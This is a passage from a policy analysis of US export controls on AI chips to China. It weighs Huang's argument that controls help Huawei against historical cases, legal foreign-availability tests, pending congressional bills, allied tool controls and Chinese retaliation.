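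The argument holds even if Huawei does not match Nvidia's best chip. A developer that cannot count on Nvidia has to adapt its software to Huawei's CANN, and staying with Huawei then takes little extra work. Its engineers learn the new tools, and the models it releases may also run well on Ascend chips for users in other countries. If Nvidia could sell freely, the same developer would probably keep writing for CUDA, and its payments would fund Nvidia's research. Washington could still threaten to cut the developer off in a crisis, but that threat loses its force once the developer has learned to manage without Nvidia.

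Huang has a commercial interest in this argument, and his credibility in Congress has suffered. A member of Congress who attended his closed-door questioning said Huang had accepted that some Nvidia chips ended up in China, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. The article still calls the point about Huawei's protected market the strongest argument against tighter controls.

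### Did the controls create the demand?

The Chinese government wanted domestic chips long before the controls. It adopted a chip policy in 2014, and Blablová and Rahman note that its 2017 AI plan identified hardware as a weakness. In November 2026 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party concluded that Beijing wants "control of the full AI stack", according to *US Congressional Committee accuses China of using smuggling and industrial* (2026). If so, selling more American chips would not change Beijing's goal.

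But Chinese companies did not act on that goal until they had to. Nvidia still had 90 percent or more of the Chinese AI chip market just before the controls, eight years after Beijing adopted its chip policy. The controls gave companies their own reason to switch. The Straits Times reported that Bob Chen, a venture capitalist in Shanghai, told AFP the November 2026 restrictions had "made everyone more determined to switch to domestic replacement". So Huang is largely right about companies, even if he is wrong about the government.

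Lifting the controls might not bring Chinese customers back to Nvidia. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Chinese company would spend $30 million to adapt its software to domestic chips, and would lose $200 million if it were cut off from Nvidia without having adapted. Adapting is worthwhile if the chance of a cutoff is above 15 percent (30 ÷ 200). The US government has changed its policy so often that the company could reasonably put the chance well above that, even in a year when sales are legal. Relaxing the controls temporarily could therefore give China more computing power without removing the incentive to replace Nvidia.

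### From money to competitive chips

Huawei already sells all the AI chips it can make, so in the short run more demand mostly raises its prices rather than its output, as happened with the Ascend 950. Huawei can spend the extra profit on research and equipment, but it cannot immediately buy high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that nobody in China can make in sufficient quantity, or lithography machines that ASML is not allowed to sell there.

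Blablová and Rahman expected each of these obstacles to take years to overcome, even with massive subsidies. Rui Ma of Tech Buzz China agrees that tighter controls could speed up Chinese chip development by making companies take it more seriously. But according to Hindustan Times, she told the *Wall Street Journal* that "it is going to take a while".

In the CSIS report *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, Wessner (2026) argues that controls can slow China's progress but cannot secure lasting American leadership. He recommends combining narrower restrictions with sustained investment in American innovation. Epoch AI's rough calculation for 2030, in which Huawei's output grows more than tenfold in two years, suggests that today's production limits could ease fairly suddenly.

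Whether Chinese chips are "good enough" depends on what they are used for. According to McGuire, the computing power needed for a frontier training run has multiplied by 4.2 each year since 2018. At that rate, it grows 74-fold in three years. If the supply of Chinese chips doubled every year, it would grow only eightfold in that time, so a company that began with just enough chips for a frontier run would end with about a ninth of what it needed.

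Most companies do not train frontier models, though. Jia Zijian, who founded an education technology company, told AFP that few developers of AI applications train their own models, and that those that do "don't need very high-end computing power". Domestic chips could therefore satisfy most Chinese customers while DeepSeek and Moonshot remained short of computing power. Training budgets also can't keep quadrupling every year. When their growth slows, slower chips will have a better chance of being good enough for frontier work too.

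### The cost to American companies

According to McGuire, Nvidia earned 20 to 25 percent of its revenue in China before the controls. Losing sales there has not left it short of money for research. In its latest quarter, its data center business earned about nine times what Huawei expects from AI chips in the whole year. While AI chips are scarce, Nvidia can also find buyers elsewhere for many of the chips it would have sold in China. The commercial cost of the controls would rise if supply caught up with demand and Nvidia needed more customers.

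Huang's comparison with 5G has a weakness on this point. The United States had no major manufacturer of 5G network equipment, so countries that rejected Huawei mostly turned to Ericsson, Nokia or Samsung. In AI chips, Huawei would have to take foreign customers from Nvidia, which already dominates the market.

It also has few chips to spare for them. At the end of 2025, McGuire found no evidence of any data center outside China that was owned and operated by a Chinese company and had a large cluster of AI chips. Blablová and Rahman note that using Huawei's chips could also expose foreign customers to American sanctions. But Huawei could begin to export in volume if its output grew as quickly as Epoch AI thinks possible around 2030. Governments on bad terms with Washington might also ignore the threat of sanctions.

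### The case for keeping the controls

McGuire supports the controls by estimating what China would gain without them. If Nvidia exported 3 million H200s to China in 2026, Chinese companies would gain more computing power than he thinks domestic factories could produce in any one year until at least 2028 or 2029. Split equally among Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance, the chips would let each company build a data center nearly three times as large as the largest one operating when he wrote. Because an H200 is about as fast as an H100, the shipment would also exceed the 2.8 million H100 equivalents that ChinaTalk estimates Chinese companies had at the end of 2025.

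This scenario rests on the doubtful assumption that Beijing would let the chips in. McGuire dismissed China's refusal of the H20 as "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to obtain better chips. Washington then offered better chips, and Beijing refused most of them too, so the American rule may have kept out far fewer than 3 million H200s. But Beijing could change its mind, and the controls on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which smugglers can sell for large premiums, probably limit Chinese companies much more than the H200 rule does.

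The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission also wants to keep the controls. Its *2026 Annual Report to Congress*, released on November 18, has a chapter on China's attempt to control every layer of AI technology. According to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI*, which relays a CNBC article, the commission found that China had not overcome its weaknesses in logic chips, memory chips and chipmaking equipment, or its lack of an equivalent to CUDA. The commission attributed the gap in computing power mainly to US restrictions and found that the Chinese military was seeking Nvidia's best chips.

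The report contains 30 recommendations, 10 of them marked as priorities, according to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026). One recommendation, Hindustan Times reports, is to block any chip exports to China that would divert chip manufacturing or AI capacity from the United States. This proposal does not depend on whether Huawei catches up, because as long as TSMC cannot make enough chips for everyone, each chip sold to China leaves one fewer for American customers.

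The commission's finding is compatible with much of Huang's argument. American controls could be the main reason China is short of computing power today and also the reason its companies need fewer American chips in ten years.

### Can controls leave China with more computing power?

The argument that export controls undermine themselves can mean that they eventually stop limiting China, although they may have gained valuable time. In a stronger version of the argument, China ends up better off than if Washington had never imposed them.

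Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) provides a way to test the ambitious version. It estimates how many times more computing power the United States will have in 2030 than Chinese companies can use, including what they rent, under two scenarios. In one, Washington lets Chinese companies rent chips through large American cloud providers. In the other, Washington strictly enforces its controls on smuggling and remote access and withdraws the H200 licenses.

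| American policy | Chinese chip production grows slowly | Chinese chip production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Looser controls | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict controls | 17 times | 5 times |

If Huang is completely right that Chinese production grows quickly under strict controls and slowly under looser ones, the American lead in 2030 is fivefold under either policy. Under any other assumption about how policy affects production, strict controls leave the United States further ahead. They would also give it a larger lead in 2027, 12 times compared with 7 times under the looser policy.

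The estimates are rounded and stop in 2030, so they can't rule out that strict controls would help China later. The same fivefold American lead would also be better for Washington under looser controls, because much of China's computing power would be in data centers run by American companies, and Washington could cut it off. Under strict controls, China would own most of the chips it used and be able to make more. Huang's argument is therefore stronger as a claim about American bargaining power than as a claim about the size of the American lead.

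The value of a temporary lead is also disputed. Rhodium Group describes a debate over recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Anthropic and others think the United States has limited time to use its lead in computing power before AI systems can build their successors on their own. If that step would give the leader a decisive advantage and is only a few years away, export controls could achieve their purpose even if they failed in 2032. If the effects of AI accumulate gradually, as Huang's side expects, the long-run loss of the Chinese market matters more.

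### Xeon processors and the Sunway TaihuLight

In August 2014 the US Commerce Department told Intel that it needed a license to supply Xeon processors and Xeon Phi accelerators for certain Chinese supercomputers. Intel applied for one, and the department refused. In February 2015 the department added three national supercomputing centers and China's National University of Defense Technology to the Entity List, saying their machines had supported work on nuclear weapons.

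One of the centers housed Tianhe-2, then the world's fastest supercomputer at 33.9 PFLOPS on the standard Linpack test. It contained 32,000 Xeons and 48,000 Xeon Phis, and its operators had planned to roughly double its speed with newer Intel chips.

In June 2016, 16 months after the listings, China introduced the Sunway TaihuLight. It reached 93 PFLOPS with 40,960 Chinese-designed processors and remained the world's fastest supercomputer for two years. Critics of export controls often cite it as an example of a ban that backfired.

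The timing makes that explanation doubtful. Developing a new processor and building a machine around it usually takes several years, so work on TaihuLight must have begun before the ban. The Sunway BlueLight, a supercomputer from 2011, already used processors from the same Chinese family. The ban may have made officials more willing to pay for domestic processors, but it did not start the program.

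The ban delayed the machine it targeted, Tianhe-2A, by roughly two to three years. The university designed its own accelerator, the Matrix-2000, to replace the Xeon Phis, and the upgraded machine reached 61.4 PFLOPS by 2018. It still used Intel's Xeons as its main processors.

TaihuLight was fast at arithmetic but had slow memory, a weakness similar to that of some Ascend chips. On HPCG, a test that depends more on moving data, it achieved only about 0.37 PFLOPS, or 0.3 percent of its theoretical peak. Tianhe-2 achieved about 0.58 PFLOPS on the same test, although it was only about a third as fast on Linpack. Scientists still used TaihuLight for serious work, including simulations of the atmosphere and of earthquakes that won the field's leading prize in 2016 and 2017.

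The last step of the argument, in which the American supplier loses the market, did not happen. The restrictions covered only a few Chinese customers, and the others kept buying Xeons. When TaihuLight appeared, Intel's processors were in about 90 percent of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, and China had more machines on that list than any other country.

The TaihuLight case applies only partly to AI chips. It shows that a well-funded Chinese program can produce a competitive chip for one prestigious machine. But TaihuLight's 40,960 processors are less than 3 percent of the number of AI chips Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, and an industry needs new chips every year. The 2015 controls also blocked sales of finished processors but did little to restrict the tools and factories a Chinese designer could use, whereas today's controls cover chips, memory and equipment. A new DeepSeek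 model trained on Ascend chips could likewise be an impressive demonstration of Chinese chip design without showing how many chips Chinese factories can make.

### Satellites without controlled American parts

The history of American satellite exports fits Huang's argument better. In 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite crashed shortly after launch. American companies helped investigate the failure, and members of Congress concluded that China had gained knowledge it could use for missiles. Congress moved commercial satellites to the munitions list, which put them under the State Department's strict arms export rules from March 1999.

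These rules covered American parts inside foreign products, so a French company needed American permission to export a satellite with even one controlled American component. In practice, Washington stopped approving launches on Chinese rockets. Thales Alenia Space, a French-Italian manufacturer, responded by designing satellites without such components. Chinese rockets launched one of them, Chinasat 6B, in 2007 and later launched others for Indonesian and European operators.

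American manufacturers' share of the world's satellite manufacturing revenue fell from roughly two-thirds in the late 1990s to around 40 percent in the mid-2000s, by commonly cited industry figures. The controls were only one cause, because demand for satellites collapsed after the telecommunications boom and European companies were improving anyway. But foreign customers complained about delays and uncertainty in American licensing, and foreign manufacturers could advertise that their satellites contained no controlled parts.

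The satellites were less independent of American control than advertised. In 2013 the American electronics company Aeroflex settled charges that it had exported controlled parts without the proper licenses, and some of those parts had gone into the satellites. Thales Alenia Space said its suppliers had misclassified the parts, and it gave up the product line. Huawei's 910C was likewise marketed as free of American control but depended on TSMC dies that should not have been in it.

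These satellite export rules stayed in force for most countries until November 2014. The Defense and State Departments had told Congress in 2012 that it could safely relax them, but the executive branch could not act without a new law, which Congress passed that December and President Obama signed in January 2013. The rules continued to limit China's launch business, which attracted only a handful of Western-built satellites in those years, and the restrictions on China remain in force. The rules gave presidents little to bargain with because Congress had set them in law.

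The satellite case depended on a friendly country having a manufacturer that could offer a comparable product. No company outside the United States and China sells AI chips that could replace Nvidia's on a large scale, so the comparison is weak for finished chips. It is much stronger for chipmaking equipment, where Dutch and Japanese companies compete with American ones and could advertise machines that contain no controlled American parts.

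### What US law says about foreign availability

In the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, Congress declared that unilateral controls on items widely available from foreign sources are generally less effective. The act requires officials considering controls on an emerging technology to take into account its development abroad, how well the controls would work, and how they would affect its development in the United States.

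The export regulations contain a more exact test. Foreign availability exists if a country can obtain an item that meets these conditions:

- It comes from a source outside the United States, which can include the country's own factories.
- It is comparable in quality to the controlled American item.
- It is available in sufficient quantity to make the American control ineffective.

In 1989 the Commerce Department used this kind of finding to lift controls on a common class of personal computers, over the Defense Department's objections. But the president can keep a control for national security reasons despite such a finding, while the government tries to persuade the other suppliers to adopt similar rules.

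Huawei's chips probably could not replace Nvidia's best products. McGuire cites a finding by DeepSeek researchers that the 910C performs about 60 percent as well as an H100. Huawei does not plan to sell a chip that exceeds the H200 in speed and memory bandwidth until late 2027. Quantity is an even larger obstacle, given the shortages. It would be easier for Huawei to replace weaker chips used for inference, some of which Nvidia can already export without a license.

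A formal challenge based on foreign availability might not get far, because the procedure applies to national security controls and the Commerce Department classifies its main controls on advanced AI chips under "regional stability". Foreign availability is therefore more likely to influence the controls through lobbying and Congress than through a petition from Nvidia.

### From chips to memory and tools

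Controls on finished chips matter less as Chinese designers improve. The limit on China is then how many chips its factories can make, which depends on foreign memory and equipment. Washington has followed this logic since 2022 by adding controls on high-bandwidth memory and more kinds of chipmaking tools.

Each move in this direction gives other governments a larger role. Nvidia and AMD in the US design most of the AI chips that China wants to buy. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea make most of the memory. ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan make equipment that a modern chip factory needs. The US can restrict some foreign-made products through the foreign direct product rule, but enforcement is much easier when the other government agrees. Taiwan, for example, put Huawei and SMIC on its own control list in 2025.

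The number of governments that must cooperate to maintain an export control depends on the product. Only ASML makes extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, so the Dutch government can keep them out of China by itself. Companies in several countries make tools for etching or depositing material, and one willing seller may be enough to supply China. If three governments each had an 80 percent chance of keeping a control for five years, and their decisions were independent, the chance that all three would keep it would be about 51 percent (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

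The Netherlands is currently the hardest case. The proposed MATCH Act would pressure allies to adopt restrictions comparable to American ones, including on older deep-ultraviolet lithography machines. The Dutch government already requires licenses for some of these machines, but its foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said during a visit to Beijing in November that he wanted to make sure the bill did not pass, according to *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026). ASML expects China's share of its sales to fall from 29.1 percent in 2025 to about 20 percent in 2026. Its chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, has warned that the bill would undermine itself by speeding up Chinese development of competing machines.

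That argument is probably weaker for lithography than for chips. A Chinese developer can adapt its software to an Ascend chip within months, but no factory has yet deployed the 28 nm lithography machine that SMEE announced in 2023. The lost sales could still push Chinese factories to test domestic tools they would otherwise ignore, and toolmakers learn from those tests how to improve their machines.

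The allies could also restrict maintenance. Factories need spare parts, software updates and visits from the manufacturer's engineers to keep their machines running well. A ban on servicing would affect machines China already owns, so stockpiling would not fully protect its factories. The ban would also hurt ASML's business and its reputation as a reliable supplier, which helps explain the Dutch opposition.

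South Korea is exposed to pressure from Beijing as well as Washington because Samsung and SK Hynix have large memory factories in China. If CXMT learns to make HBM in volume, Seoul would also have less reason to restrict sales to China, because its companies would lose business without depriving China of memory.

### Will the rules stay in force?

American export controls have changed direction so often that it is hard to predict from their effectiveness whether they will last. Head Topics' *Nvidia Reinstates Huang as CEO* compares their complexity and constant revision to those of the US tax code. It also describes how one reversal affected computing power. The Trump administration stopped enforcing Biden's worldwide licensing system in May 2025 but did not formally replace it until November 2026. During that time, data centers grew quickly in countries such as Singapore, where Chinese companies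 could rent capacity.

Congress may soon make the rules more stable. Legislators of both parties have cleared three export control bills for inclusion in the annual defense bill (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, Bloomberg, December 2026). Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century, so the measures have a good chance of becoming law, though it had not voted on the final text when the article was published.

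| Bill | Main provisions | Sense of durability it affects most |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Bars sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restricts remote access | Rules in force |
| Chip Security Act | Requires location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad | Limits on compute |
| MATCH Act | Pushes allies to match American tool controls, then imposes them on foreign companies | Limits on compute |

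As introduced, the AI Overwatch Act would also require the Commerce Department to notify Congress 30 days before approving certain chip licenses, which Congress could block with a joint resolution, according to Kasanmascheff in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. A House committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 2 in January. But the president can veto a joint resolution, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January 2027, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. They would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans to override a veto.

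The ban on Blackwell-class chips would bind the president more firmly, but only for 18 months. Nvidia is already selling its next generation, and by mid-2028 a Blackwell chip might be as far behind the best one as the H200 is now. If Congress let the ban expire, China could then start buying chips that American companies no longer considered advanced but that could still give it a great deal of computing power.

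The MATCH Act would give US officials 150 days to negotiate with allies, with a possible extension of up to 90 days. If the bill became law at the end of December 2026, the controls might not apply to foreign companies until late August 2027. Chinese factories would then have eight months to order equipment, much as Chinese companies stockpiled HBM before the 2024 controls took full effect. Negotiators have also replaced the bill's outright ban on servicing restricted machines with a requirement that ASML and other companies get US permission first.

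The Chip Security Act could help the limits on computing power last even if no other rule changed. Nvidia and other companies had questioned whether tracking was technically feasible, but on November 30 Nvidia announced that it would require specialized cloud companies outside the United States to use software that can report where its processors are. Tracking would make it harder to divert chips, but it would not recover those already in China.

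President Trump's position remains uncertain. He opposes selling Blackwell chips to China, yet he allowed sales of the H200 and helped Huang regain his job. In 2025 Nvidia and the White House got an earlier measure, the Gain AI Act, removed from the defense bill. It would have given American customers the first chance to buy advanced chips.

### Chinese retaliation

Beijing can make American controls too damaging for Washington to keep. The clearest example began on September 29, 2025, when the Commerce Department extended the Entity List's restrictions to subsidiaries at least half owned by listed companies. On October 9, Beijing announced broad controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets, motors and weapons. Trump and Xi met three weeks later, and the two governments suspended both measures for a year, the American one after about six weeks in effect.

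Allies are vulnerable too. In the same period, the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips for cars and appliances. Beijing blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, European carmakers began running short of parts, and the Dutch government suspended its order in November. That experience may be one reason the Netherlands opposes the MATCH Act.

In July 2026 Beijing denounced the plan to add the export control bills to the defense bill, calling it a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Its commerce ministry also called the November rule on remote access an abuse of export controls. Although these are only statements, Rhodium Group expects fear of retaliation to help keep Washington from committing fully to either strict or loose controls.

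China can also weaken its leverage over rare earths by using it. After Beijing restricted shipments to Japan in 2010, Japan invested in mines and processing outside China, but this cut its dependence on Chinese rare earths only from about 90 percent to about 60 percent over the following decade or so. If advanced chips are at least as hard to replace as rare earths, American controls could keep limiting China well into the 2030s while becoming steadily less valuable in negotiations.

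### Reading the indicators together

Most indicators of substitution are ambiguous on their own, but some combinations have fairly clear implications. The table assumes that other conditions stay the same.

| Combination of indicators | Rules in force | Limits on compute | Bargaining power |
|---|---|---|---|
| The domestic share rises, total computing power falls, and smuggled chips become more expensive | Supporters can argue that the rules work | Strong | High if Beijing would accept foreign chips |
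| The domestic share and total computing power both rise, while smuggled chips become cheaper | Nvidia has a better case for repeal | Weakening | Falling |
| Chinese companies want permitted chips, but Beijing refuses them | Washington could relax the rules with little immediate effect | Beijing sets the limit for those chips | Low unless Washington offers something Beijing wants more |
| Beijing permits foreign chips, but companies still choose domestic ones | Foreign availability becomes a serious argument | Weak for the uses in question | Low for finished chips |
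| Developers train frontier models on domestic chips, but teardowns find foreign HBM | Pressure grows for stricter memory controls | Still strong through memory | Moderate, and shared with South Korea |
| Tool imports stay low after stockpiles run out, while SMIC and CXMT keep expanding | Allies have less reason to keep their rules | Failing at the level of factories | Low for Washington and its allies |
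| Congress passes the bills, but the Netherlands and Japan refuse to match them | More secure in the United States | Strong for chips, uncertain for tools | Lower, because the president has less to offer |
| Beijing restricts rare earths and Washington suspends a rule in response | Insecure | Weaker while the suspension lasts | China has the stronger position |
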